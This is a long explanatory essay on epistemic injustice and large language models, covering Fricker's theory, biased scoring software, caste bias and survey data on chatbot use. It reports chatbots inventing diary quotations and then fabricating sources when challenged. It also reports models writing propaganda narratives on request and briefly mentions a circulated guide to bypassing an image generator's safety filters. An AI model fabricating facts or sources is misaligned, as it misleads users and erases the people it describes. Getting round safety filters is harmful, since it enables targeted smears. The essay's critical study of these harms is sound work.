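# Epistemic injustice and large language models used as everyday sources of knowledge

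## What is epistemic injustice, and how do language models come into it?

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, meaning someone who has knowledge, can pass it on and can make sense of their own experience. Philosophers developed the idea to describe how people treat each other, such as when a jury refuses to believe a truthful witness because of his race. More recently, some have applied it to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. People now use these programs to look things up, and critics worry that answers about some communities, and answers given to some users, are worse in ways that repeat older patterns of who counts as an authority.

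Jordan Sand, who teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University, described a small failure of this sort in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026). For some years he has given his students a paragraph from the diary of a 16-year-old girl he calls Setsuko S. In August 1944 she was living in the Japanese countryside and working in an aeroplane factory. She had read in the newspaper about the mass suicides of Japanese civilians on Saipan, a Pacific island that US forces had just taken, and she wrote that she wanted to be no weaker than the women who had died there. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online.

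Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko S. had said about Saipan. Gemini Pro's answer described her as a typist on the island, attributed to her diary an opening line that Sand traced to a Japanese soldier's diary, and described her shift from pride to disillusionment. ChatGPT produced several lines of invented quotation. When Sand asked for sources, both chatbots produced more false details. DeepSeek correctly answered that it had no verifiable record of such a diary.

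This was one question put to three programs, and Sand hesitates to generalise from it. But both invented answers placed Setsuko in the battle of Saipan. Most English-language text that connects Japan with Saipan concerns the battle, and Sand thinks this is why. A student relying on Gemini would have read about a girl who lost faith in the war, when the real Setsuko had absorbed the propaganda and embroidered it. A more probable story had replaced hers, although nobody had disbelieved her. Whether this wrongs her or is only a mistake about her depends on how one defines epistemic injustice.

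### Testimonial injustice

The standard account comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*. When someone tells you something, you have to decide how far to believe it. On her view, you are obliged to match your belief to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. Believing a speaker more than their evidence and competence deserve is a credibility excess, and believing them less than they deserve is a credibility deficit.

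For Fricker, testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. Giving a speaker too much credibility does not normally wrong her in this way, because it does not insult her as a knower. Fricker's one exception is a member of a ruling elite whom everybody has flattered since childhood, and who may become so closed-minded that all the excess credibility, taken together, has wronged him. Fricker also does not treat credibility as a good like wealth, where one person's surplus raises the question of another's fair share, because credibility is not generally in short supply.

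Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young Black man, is on trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. The defence shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a boyhood accident. He tells the truth, but the all-white jury does not believe him. When he explains that he did odd jobs for Mayella because he felt sorry for her, the jurors think this presumptuous, since pity implies that a Black man might be better placed than a white woman. Fricker stresses that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, because prejudice has distorted their judgement. By disbelieving him, they wrong him and also miss the knowledge he was trying to give them.

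Fricker does not count every misjudgement that looks unfair as testimonial injustice. She imagines an ethicist who talks shop with a man and discounts his views on moral theory because she takes him for a medic, his university's website having listed him under medical sciences. He is in fact a medical ethicist, so the ethicist has given him too little credit, but Fricker considers this an innocent error. She reaches the same verdict if the mistake came from a hopelessly careless web search, because carelessness is an epistemic fault. A credibility deficit is unjust only if something in the hearer's judgement is ethically bad, and Fricker proposes that this is prejudice.

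According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker defines the relevant kind of prejudice as a widely held, disparaging association between a social group and some attribute, which resists counter-evidence because of an ethically bad emotional investment. The entry gives the example of Solomon, a boy from an isolated village who grows up believing that women are poor abstract thinkers. His belief is false but not irrational while he has met no evidence against it. If he still holds it after studying beside able women at university, it has become a culpable prejudice. Much of the later dispute about LLMs is over whether a program could meet this condition, and whether it needs to.

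Fricker also distinguishes incidental injustices from systematic ones. Journal referees with a dogmatic dislike of some research method do a testimonial injustice to the scientists who use it, and may wreck their careers, but those scientists don't face the same prejudice in court or in a job interview. Robinson, by contrast, faces racial prejudice everywhere. Systematic injustice is Fricker's central case because it connects the disbelief to a person's other social disadvantages.

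### Hermeneutical injustice

A person can also be disadvantaged before anyone judges her credibility. In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, Fricker (2006) argued that unequal power can bias the shared understanding people use to interpret social life. A person suffers hermeneutical injustice (from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation) when she cannot understand or communicate an important experience because her group had too little part in shaping shared concepts.

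Her example is sexual harassment before it had a name. Carmita Wood left her job in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University because of persistent sexual advances from her boss. When she applied for unemployment benefit, the claims investigator asked why she had quit. According to the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller, quoted in the University of Canberra publication BroadAgenda, Wood was at a loss to describe what had happened and answered that her reasons were personal. The state refused her claim. Activists at Cornell later settled on the phrase "sexual harassment", and women in her position could then understand what was happening to them and explain it to an official.

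No individual hearer has to be at fault in such a case, and Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice purely structural. Everyone lacks the concept, including the harasser, but only the person harassed is harmed by the lack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Fricker's own comparison with a state that provides free health care but no dental care. Everyone has the same gap in coverage, but only people who cannot afford a dentist suffer for it. The two forms of injustice can also compound each other. Before doctors recognised post-partum depression, a woman who had it struggled to describe her state, and a prejudiced listener could take her halting description as one more reason to dismiss her.

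Berenstain, in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, seriously criticizes the Wood example, pointing out that Fricker relied on Brownmiller's description of Wood's state of mind and not on anything Wood said. Before she resigned, Wood complained to the man's superior, who dismissed the complaint, and at her hearing she called the man a "dirty old man" who treated women as inferior beings. This evidence suggests that Wood understood her situation quite well and that the people with power over her refused to understand it. The criticism seems right about Wood, but it doesn't refute the general concept, since Berenstain accepts that some victims cannot make sense of what is happening to them. It does mean that we should distinguish having no words for an experience from having words that powerful people do not use or will not learn.

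### Earlier accounts of silencing

Berenstain's larger complaint is that Fricker wrote as though nobody had theorised these things before. Black women in the United States had been analysing sexual coercion by employers for generations. Berenstain quotes Nancy White, who had done paid work for more than sixty years, telling the anthropologist John Gwaltney that white men harassed Black girls because no one could stop them. In 1984 the literary critic Hortense Spillers described a "lexical gap", a lack of words for Black women's sexual agency, which is close to what Fricker later called hermeneutical injustice.

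Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, trace the concept to two other sources. The postcolonial theorist Gayatri Spivak argued in 1988 that elites presume to speak for the people they disenfranchise, so that even resistance has to pass through the oppressor's channels. She held that the "subaltern" cannot speak in this sense. The term covers colonised people, the lower castes, the working class, women, and above all those who belong to several of these groups. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described a body of knowledge that Black women build from lived experience and pass on through community and dialogue, outside the institutions that ignore it. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that Fricker gave such work too little credit, but they keep her framework because later writing on algorithms has relied on it.

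*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) uses a looser definition than Fricker's. It defines epistemic injustice in general as anything that entails someone "being wronged in its capacity as a knower". This definition does not mention a hearer or prejudice, and it can also include distributive wrongs, in which some people get an unfairly small share of goods such as education or expertise. An LLM fits this definition much more easily than it fits Fricker's account of the courtroom.

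### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next in a text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Developers first set the model's weights by pretraining. They gather an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and have the model predict each next fragment, adjusting the weights when it is wrong. The model learns to complete "the capital of France is" correctly without anyone entering that fact, because the right answer helps it predict many documents.

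Before a model is trained on the text, automatic filters remove duplicates, spam and pages that score badly on some measure of quality, and developers decide roughly how much of each language to keep. These are choices about which writing is worth learning from, although the people making them may think of them as cleaning the data.

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers tune it, first on examples of good answers and then on human preferences. People compare alternative answers, though other models now do some of this work, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Human raters can reward only the qualities they can notice, and an answer about an unfamiliar place can look excellent to someone who cannot check it.

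A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its trained weights without consulting any document. It tends to be good for facts that thousands of documents repeat and poor for the long tail, the many facts that each appear in only a few documents. Many chatbots supplement it with retrieval, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to answer from. Retrieval helps when the documents exist in a searchable form, but for Setsuko's diary there was nothing to fetch.

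When neither memory nor retrieval supplies an answer, a language model can still generate likely words. Given a Japanese woman's name and the words "diary" and "Saipan", a likely continuation is a plausible but invented wartime diary, written as confidently as a correct answer. Researchers usually call such confident errors hallucinations. The alternative is abstention, meaning a refusal to answer or a reply such as "I don't know". DeepSeek's reply to Sand was an example, and developers can train models to respond this way. Abstaining is better than inventing a diary, but a community whose questions mostly go unanswered is still poorly served.

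### The argument in four steps

The case that LLMs commit or spread epistemic injustice on a large scale runs as follows.

1. Many people take an LLM's answer as their first source on a question, and often as their last.
2. These answers are less reliable about some communities, and for some users, and the gaps run along existing lines of power.
3. Such failures wrong people as knowers.
4. Scale and feedback make the pattern hard to correct, so the models act as gatekeepers.

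If all four hold, wide use of LLMs would help preserve global hierarchies of recognition and authority. One of these hierarchies places the Global South (the countries of Africa, Latin America, and much of Asia and Oceania with less economic and academic power) below Europe and North America.

The opening claim is that LLMs are becoming a default knowledge interface, the tool people consult first, and often the only one they consult, when they want to find something out. This claim is more about people's habits than about the technology. Those habits matter because a wrong answer does less damage to a reader who goes on to consult a book.

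A language model has a reliability gap when it answers correctly and completely more often for some subjects, languages or groups of users than for others. A model can be unreliable about a group of people or for a group of users, and the two can harm different people. If an English speaker asks about the history of a small community and the model makes something up, it is unreliable about that community, whose members may never see the answer. If a speaker of a low-resource language (one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it) asks an ordinary medical question and gets a worse answer than an English speaker would, the model is unreliable for that user.

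Caste in India is one example of "existing lines of power". *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* (Christopher) reports that when Dhiraj Singha asked ChatGPT to polish the English of a fellowship application, it also gave him the surname Sharma, which is associated with privileged castes. His own surname signals that he is Dalit, a member of the castes at the bottom of the old hierarchy. The application had not included his surname, and ChatGPT had apparently guessed one from his email address. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) found related patterns in newer models. When asked about a successful entrepreneur called Sunita Kamble, Gemini described a Dalit woman with a sustainable packaging company. When the surname was Sharma, it described the venture-backed founder of an AI health company who had appeared on several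 "30 Under 30" lists. The pattern varies between models, and Grok, another chatbot, was more likely to keep both Dalit surnames and the mention of caste.

The philosophical argument that unreliable answers wrong people as knowers has several versions, depending on whether the victim is the person described, the person asking or a community whose concepts drop out of use. Between people, testimonial injustice requires a credibility deficit on the speaker's side. Kay and colleagues argue that with an algorithm it also requires a credibility excess on the machine's side, so that readers trust its output over the people who lived through the events.

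Gatekeeping means determining, by intention or in effect, which claims and people reach an audience. Mollema's example from before AI is academia, where prestigious scholars and select journals limit what marginal perspectives can contribute. An LLM would be a gatekeeper only in effect, since nobody at the company need have decided to leave anyone out. Kay and colleagues give reasons to think its errors would be unusually hard to correct: a single model reaches a mass audience, its output seems objective, and a biased account is difficult to retract once it has spread. They also describe a feedback loop in which a model is most likely to reproduce the voices already dominant online, which amplifies them and makes other voices even harder to hear.

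Surveys can measure how people use chatbots, and tests can measure how often the answers are wrong and about whom, but neither can establish that a wrong answer is an injustice. Someone could accept every measurement of uneven reliability and still regard it as a product defect that the developer ought to repair but that wrongs nobody as a knower.

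## Which kinds of epistemic injustice can a language model cause?

Philosophers were applying the concept of epistemic injustice to software before chatbots became common. The programs they studied mostly produced scores rather than text, such as a person's risk of reoffending, and officials acted on those scores. Much of the vocabulary for discussing epistemic injustice in language models comes from that work, though not all of it transfers well.

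### Scores that people could not contest

*Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) discusses Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York State with an excellent record of rehabilitation. The parole board refused to release him, citing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that makes COMPAS treats the weight of each input as a trade secret. By comparing his answers and score with those of other inmates, Rodriguez worked out that one survey question had probably raised his score. He took this to his supervisor, who agreed and wrote to the prison system asking it to reassess the score, but nothing changed.

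Symons and Alvarado think Rodriguez suffered a hermeneutical injustice, because secrecy kept him from understanding the decision about him. The supervisor suffered a testimonial harm, since the supervisor's word counted for less than the program's output. They don't consider that harm unjust, because the supervisor was not subject to the decision.

Calling Rodriguez's case hermeneutical injustice seems like a stretch. In Fricker's account, Carmita Wood lacked a concept for her experience. Rodriguez had the concept of an unfair score but lacked a fact about the program, which the company knew and withheld. Symons and Alvarado can include his case only because they count missing criteria as well as missing words and ideas.

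A case from US medicine is closer to ordinary disbelief. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, describes Kathryn, a woman with severe abdominal pain from endometriosis. In July 2020 a hospital discharged her while she was still unwell, largely because she had a high score on NarxCare, a program that estimates patients' risk of misusing opioids. She had never misused drugs, but the hospital gave the score more weight than her word. Her score was probably high because of strong medicine for her sick pets. Pozzi argues that doctors treat the score as a marker of trustworthiness, a sign of how far to believe a patient. Another doctor can in principle correct a mistake caused by one doctor's prejudice, but a score that follows the patient from clinic to clinic leaves what Pozzi calls a "contestability vacuum". *Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated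 Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that NarxCare is still in wide use.

In a companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), Pozzi argues that the program also changes what "addiction" means in practice. Its inputs include how far a patient travels to a pharmacy and how many doctors she has seen, so someone who lives in the countryside or has a complicated illness looks more like an addict. Doctors and patients still use the same word, but the program applies it by criteria they can neither see nor revise. Pozzi calls this automated hermeneutical appropriation.

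Software can also hide an injustice by isolating people from one another. Women at Cornell arrived at the phrase "sexual harassment" by meeting and comparing experiences, but Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, point out that personalised advertising allows no such comparison. In 2015 Datta and colleagues reported that setting a Google profile's gender to female reduced the number of adverts for high-paying jobs. Scientists had to find this difference because a woman who sees only low-paid jobs can't tell what men are seeing. Milano and Prunkl call this isolation epistemic fragmentation. It can keep a new concept from forming, keep decision-makers from adopting a concept that a community already has, or keep someone from applying a familiar concept, such as discrimination, to her own case.

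### From scores to statements

A language model can also produce scores, but it mostly produces statements. Kay and colleagues argue that this changes its role, because people can take its output as testimony, explanation or interpretation. COMPAS could only place Rodriguez on a scale its designers had chosen, whereas a chatbot could produce a story about him for readers he will never meet, without his knowing that the story exists.

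This makes the wrong harder to notice, since there is no decision to appeal and no official to write to. Fragmentation also carries over, because each user reads an answer alone and does not see what other people get. But statements are easier to contest than scores in one way. Nobody outside the company could check the weights in COMPAS, whereas a reader can check a date or a quotation against a book, if the book exists and the reader looks.

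Kay and colleagues distinguish four kinds of epistemic injustice that such systems can cause.

| Kind | What happens | Who is wronged | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats and spreads prejudiced accounts | People whose word those accounts discredit | Biases in the training data |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | Someone uses a model to fabricate material against a person or group | The targets | Deliberate prompting, often around safety filters |
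| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model erases or misportrays a group's experience | The group in question | Missing cultural context, which developers and raters fail to notice |
| Access injustice | Some users get less or worse information because of who they are or which language they use | The users | Uneven support for languages and groups |

Kay and colleagues take their example of amplification from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In January 2023 NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write up 100 false narratives, and it produced 80. GPT-4 produced all 100 that March. One response, in the voice of the Chinese Communist Party, described the camps where China has detained Uyghurs as vocational training centres, which contradicts extensive eyewitness testimony. Kay and colleagues concede that this was a simulation of misinformation. The example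 shows that the model had learned these narratives and could reproduce them. But NewsGuard had asked for falsehoods, so the example fits manipulation at least as well. The same account given in reply to a neutral question would be better evidence of amplification.

Their example of manipulation itself is Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft program that generates pictures from written requests. Users of the forum 4chan circulated a guide to bypassing its safety filters to make white supremacist memes, and investigators at Bellingcat reproduced the abuse. Sometimes the manipulator does not need to generate anything. A candidate for the US Congress claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake, and people could consider the claim only because they knew that convincing fakes existed.

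Fricker would probably not count all of this as epistemic injustice. As Symons and Alvarado recount, she imagines someone who lies to ruin another person's credibility with a third. The liar does something wrong, but doesn't think less of the victim as a knower. The person who believes the lie gives the victim too little credit, but may be blameless. Kay and colleagues include deliberate fabrication because it exploits and reinforces existing prejudice. This seems like a reasonable extension, although their category then covers both the attack and the disbelief that follows.

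Kay and colleagues illustrate hermeneutical ignorance with a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney, in which a time traveller takes group selfies with people of the past. Native Americans, feudal Japanese warriors, and Aztec warriors standing beside Spanish conquistadors all grin at the camera like modern Americans. The blogger Jenka Gurfinkel pointed out that many cultures do not smile this way in photographs. Kay and colleagues trace such errors to the models' lack of embodied knowledge and cultural history. The pictures would also be explained more simply if selfies in the training data mostly show people smiling. Either way, they give other cultures an American expression. Mollema goes further and argues that language models may cause "generative hermeneutical erasure", the gradual loss of non-Western ways of making sense of the world.

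The example of access injustice concerns GPT-3.5, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) asked the model in different languages how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, it gave lower figures on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, the northern Kurdish language. For Israeli airstrikes, it gave higher figures in Arabic than in Hebrew, and it was more likely to deny in Hebrew that one of the strikes had happened.

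If the averages differ, the model misinformed readers of at least one language, but those readers may not have been the marginalised ones. If the higher figures were closer to the truth, the model was misinforming people who asked in Turkish and Hebrew, the languages of the side that had carried out the strikes. Kay and colleagues argue that low figures also wrong people who criticise the violence, by undermining their credibility. That would be a testimonial wrong, and its victims could include people who have never used the model. Kay and colleagues also cite a study that fits the category better. Mengesha and colleagues (2021) found that African American users had trouble controlling voice-activated devices unless they changed how they spoke.

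Kay and colleagues treat unequal access as a form of hermeneutical injustice, but having worse information is different from lacking a concept. Symons and Alvarado would call unequal access a distributive wrong. They reserve "epistemic injustice" for discriminatory wrongs, which lower someone's standing as a knower, and illustrate the difference with the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*. Chris's teacher gives him extra help because she assumes a Black pupil must know less. He gets more than his share of teaching and is still wronged. A Kurmanji speaker who gets worse answers receives less than her share, though perhaps nobody has judged her ability.

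### How trust in a machine can discredit a person

Kay and colleagues claim that testimonial injustice through an algorithm requires a credibility excess for the machine. This seems at first to conflict with Fricker's view that credibility is not generally in short supply, since I can believe my doctor and still believe my neighbour.

Credibility becomes scarce when two sources contradict each other. The two accounts cannot both be true, so the probabilities a reader assigns to them cannot add up to more than 1. Suppose a chatbot denies that a massacre took place and a survivor describes it. A reader who is 90% confident in the chatbot's denial can be at most 10% confident in the survivor's account. If the survivor's evidence and competence justify 80% confidence, the reader's excessive trust in the chatbot has caused them to trust the survivor too little, even if they had no prior opinion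 of the survivor.

Symons and Alvarado give an invented example of how this works inside an institution. A dean must decide whether to make an offer to keep an art historian who might leave. Analytics software reports that her departure would not affect the university's reputation. The head of her department says it would be a serious loss, but the dean follows the software. Such software relies on recent citations and often misses exhibition catalogues, which matter a great deal in art history. Symons and Alvarado argue that if the software were replaced by a consultant with a checklist, a calculator and no knowledge of the field, it would be obvious that the dean had wrongly overridden an expert. They call this a mild testimonial injustice.

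They also accept that if the software were the better judge, the department head should defer to it and would suffer no such harm. So whether trust in a machine is excessive depends on how reliable the machine is on the question being asked. Language models are more reliable on some subjects than on others. Someone who has found a chatbot right about chemistry and French history may trust it just as much on the history of a small community, where it is much less reliable.

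The claim that the injustice requires a credibility excess is probably too strong. A reader who already despises the survivor may use the chatbot's answer as a pretext without trusting it much. In other cases, readers do not choose between sources. The students who might have believed Gemini's account of Setsuko S. would never have seen her diary, so they would not have weighed it and rejected it.

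Mollema applies the idea to the model's users. A model's surplus of credibility can create a deficit for ordinary users, especially non-Western ones, by making them doubt what they know from their own culture when the model's output conflicts with it. Tom Robinson, by contrast, never doubted his own account, though the jury disbelieved him. A test of what third parties believe would not detect users' self-doubt.

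### Wrongs to inquirers and to people who stop speaking

The four kinds hardly cover people who try to find something out and fail. *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* (Miragoli, 2024) proposes the term zetetic injustice (from a Greek word for seeking) for unjustly obstructing someone's inquiry. In one case, adapted from Robin Wall Kimmerer's *Braiding Sweetgrass*, Indigenous pickers tell a botany student called Laure that some ways of harvesting sweetgrass improve the crop. Her academic committee rejects the topic on the grounds that everyone knows harvesting damages plants. Later research proves the pickers right, but Miragoli thinks Laure would have been wronged even if it had proved them wrong, because the committee blocked the inquiry for a bad reason. In a parallel case, a girl called Irina searches Google to understand her feelings for other girls. The results are mostly written from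 a heterosexual point of view, and many are sexualised.

Miragoli blames epistemic conformism, his term for the tendency to treat information as relevant only if, and because, it is statistically dominant. He argues that this is a fault even in a system that answers most questions accurately, because frequency should not decide what matters. This seems overstated, since agreement among many independent sources is evidence, and Miragoli himself notes that conformism can screen out neo-Nazis as well as climate scientists. But many web pages copy one another, and their number is then weak evidence. The argument also fits a simple ranking system better than a current chatbot, which developers have tuned and which may consult documents before answering.

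A machine can also take the hearer's place, as it does in Miragoli's cases. An automated system rejects the asylum application of Negasi, a young Ethiopian man, although his story is true, because its training data contained prejudiced associations between Black people and deception. Miragoli calls this testimonial spurning. The system treats Negasi's words as an application but does not give him what they entitled him to. A language model that screened applications could do the same, and this would be closer to Fricker's courtroom example than anything a model writes about people.

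The philosopher Kristie Dotson describes testimonial smothering, in which, as Kay and colleagues explain it, a speaker is so used to being dismissed or misunderstood that she holds back her testimony. A chatbot could contribute to this if readers keep citing its version of events against people in a community. Some of those people may then stop writing their own accounts, which would leave less text for the next model to learn from. So far, this is only a plausible mechanism.

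Dotson's notion of contributory injustice applies when the necessary concepts already exist. Mollema quotes the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who says people commit it when they rely on unsuitable concepts and refuse to use better ones that would let them understand someone's contribution. Pohlhaus calls this refusal wilful hermeneutical ignorance. Berenstain's account of Carmita Wood fits well, since Wood could describe her boss's behaviour but the officials would not take up her description. It is hard to see how a model could be wilful, but the people in charge of it can be. Kay and colleagues apply Pohlhaus's term to developers who fail to fix a misrepresentation after the people concerned have explained it to them. On this view, a model's first mistake about a community may be innocent, but its developers may be at fault if they have been told about the mistake and later versions repeat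 it.

Smooth prose may make such gaps harder to spot. Ramsoomair (2025) argues in *Pressing Matters* that language models reduce "epistemic friction", José Medina's term for the clash of perspectives that shows people what their own view leaves out.

Medina also distinguishes recognition deficits, in which a group goes unseen, from misrecognition, in which a group is visible but subject to false and distorted stories. The replies about Setsuko S. illustrate both. DeepSeek abstained, which left her unrecognised, while Gemini misrecognised her as a typist on Saipan. Training a model to abstain more often will replace some misrecognition with recognition deficits.

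### Three invented cases

Consider how these categories apply to three simple failures.

- **The village.** A student asks a chatbot how a hill village began. The answer is that a colonial officer founded it as a market. In fact families had moved there generations earlier to escape a flood, and their descendants say so to anyone who asks.
- **The novelist.** A teacher asks for ten important novels about migration. All ten exist and the descriptions are accurate. A Bolivian novelist whose work is at least as good never appears, for this teacher or for others.
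- **The nurse.** A nurse who learned English as an adult asks about a vaccine, with some mistakes in her grammar. The answer leaves out an exception for pregnant patients. A colleague who asks the same thing in fluent English gets the exception.

The villagers are misrecognised. If the model picked up the story from a colonial gazetteer that dismissed local accounts, this is also amplified testimonial injustice, and a student who then disbelieves a villager completes the injustice. If the model confused two villages with similar names, it may be only an error. The student can't tell from the answer which happened, because the wording would be the same in both cases.

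The novelist has a recognition deficit. The testimonial categories don't easily fit her case because nobody has disbelieved her, and Miragoli's idea of a wrong to inquirers applies more to the teacher than to her. One list is weak evidence, because any list of ten leaves out good books. The complaint becomes serious only if many lists omit writers like her but include comparable writers from richer countries.

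The nurse suffers access injustice, and her patients may suffer more than she does. She may also suffer performatively produced hermeneutical injustice, Medina's term, described by Milano and Prunkl, for when people treat someone as unintelligible because of her style of expression. If the model gave a simpler answer because text with grammatical mistakes usually comes from people who want less detail, she missed the information because of her style. If she now asks a colleague to word her questions, or stops asking, that begins to resemble smothering.

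The model is unreliable in a straightforward sense about the village and for the nurse, and a test with known answers could detect either problem. But in the novelist's case, every statement in the list is true and there is no agreed complete answer to compare it with, so a test would need an independent standard for whose novels deserved a place.

Other complaints would remain even if every answer were right. According to the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*, Alvarado thinks an algorithm can cause epistemic injustice even when it does a task better than a person, partly because nobody can see how it reached its answer. This worry is mainly about opacity, so it is compatible with his and Symons's view that the department head should defer to better software. Manipulation doesn't require an unreliable model either, since a model that follows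 instructions more reliably can also write more convincing smears for someone who asks for them.

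## Have language models become the default way to look things up?

The argument's first step was that many people take an LLM's answer as their first source on a question, and often as their last. The evidence is stronger that it is their first source than that it is their last. Hundreds of millions of people look things up with a chatbot, and search engines show generated answers to many others who didn't ask for one. But in the countries with good surveys, most people still don't use a chatbot for information in a given week, and there is little evidence on how often people stop at a generated answer.

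### How many people ask chatbots for information

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people on Earth if each user is one person. Alphabet said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures shouldn't be added together, because many people use both products and a monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month.

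Much of this use is for something other than looking things up. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* describes how researchers at OpenAI and Harvard classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University (UNU), reports that the share of messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24%. At 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, 24% would be about 600 million requests for information.

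That share is probably too low for our purposes. The study put another 29% of messages under "practical guidance", which includes tutoring. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, point out that this category can include questions about both symptoms and religious practice. More recently, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that asking for information or clarification was still the largest category outside work, although at work people increasingly have ChatGPT carry out tasks.

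*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a Reuters Institute survey of how people in general use generative AI. In the previous week, 38% of respondents had used it to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Only 18% had used it to answer factual questions, and 24% to research a topic. If the 38% figure rises by another 14 points, more than half of respondents will be getting information this way in 2027.

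The survey in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covered Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of these countries is in Africa or South Asia, so we can't learn much from the survey about the people most likely to encounter the worst gaps in reliability.

### Answers that nobody asked for

Search engines such as Google and Bing now often generate a short answer and show it separately from the usual links. In August 2026, 59% of US adults said they saw these AI summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common or people may be better at noticing them. In the nine-country survey, 57% had seen or engaged with a generated answer in the previous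 week.

Exposure to AI-generated search answers varies a lot between countries. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered six countries. In Argentina, 70% of people had seen such an answer in the previous week, compared with 64% in the UK, 61% in the US and 29% in France, where Google had not yet launched its AI overviews. Exposure therefore seems to depend heavily on whether Google has launched the feature, regardless of what users would have chosen.

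This is the best evidence that LLMs have become a default, in the sense of a default setting on a phone. People who search the web as they always have may now read a model's answer first, and they have to take an extra step to avoid it.

### Richer and poorer countries

Sources disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites an estimate that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. It also cites Microsoft's finding that adoption grew twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. But *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

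Use can grow faster in poor countries than in rich ones even as the gap between them widens. If use rises from 2% to 10% of people in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one, it grows fivefold in the poor country and only doubles in the rich one, but the gap widens from 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap in ChatGPT use may have started to close since then, because OpenAI found that messages per person rose faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere in the second quarter of 2026.

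Language matters as well as income. People who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, and among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share. However, Daepp and Slaughter cite a study which found that adoption in countries where low-resource languages predominate was 20% lower than demographics, wealth and internet access would predict. In their own 2024 data from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, English was heavily over-represented among users in Asia and Africa, and the languages that models handled badly were especially rare. Some of these users may prefer English for schoolwork or office work, but others probably used it because the chatbot was poor in their first language.

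### What a reader can see in a single answer

In the earlier example, a student asks a language model how a hill village began, and it answers that a colonial officer founded it. A list of links might have included a colonial history, a tourist site and a page by the village association. The student would have had to read more than one of them, and many students wouldn't. But the names of the sites show whose account each one is, readers can see that the accounts disagree, and a student who finds nothing written by a villager can at least notice that it's missing.

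An encyclopedia article is also a single text, but if it works like Wikipedia, it has footnotes, a public record of every edit and a page where editors argue. Few readers open these, but one reader who knows about the flood can correct the article for later readers.

A chatbot's answer may also have links, and a good answer will say that accounts differ. That could serve a hurried student better than ten links she never opens. But she can't see what the model left out, and she can ask for another version of the story only if she suspects there is one. A villager who sees the answer and objects has no shared page to correct, and the next student may get the same mistake in different words.

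Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that even reliable answers weaken people's incentive to seek reflective knowledge. On Hila's account, people have reflective knowledge when they understand why a claim is true or, failing that, have consistently assessed the reliability of its source. The argument is philosophical and not based on measurements, and a good encyclopedia or a good doctor could have the same effect. But the effect is more worrying when reliability is uneven, because readers who have lost the habit of checking are less likely to notice where the answers get worse.

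### Ozturkcan on zero-click answers

Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, gives the most direct argument that this kind of interface is itself unjust. She defines zero-click AI as a public system that combines material from several sources into an answer on the platform's own page, encourages people to read it there, and doesn't prominently show where each part came from. This definition excludes older search snippets that quoted a page word for word beside a visible link.

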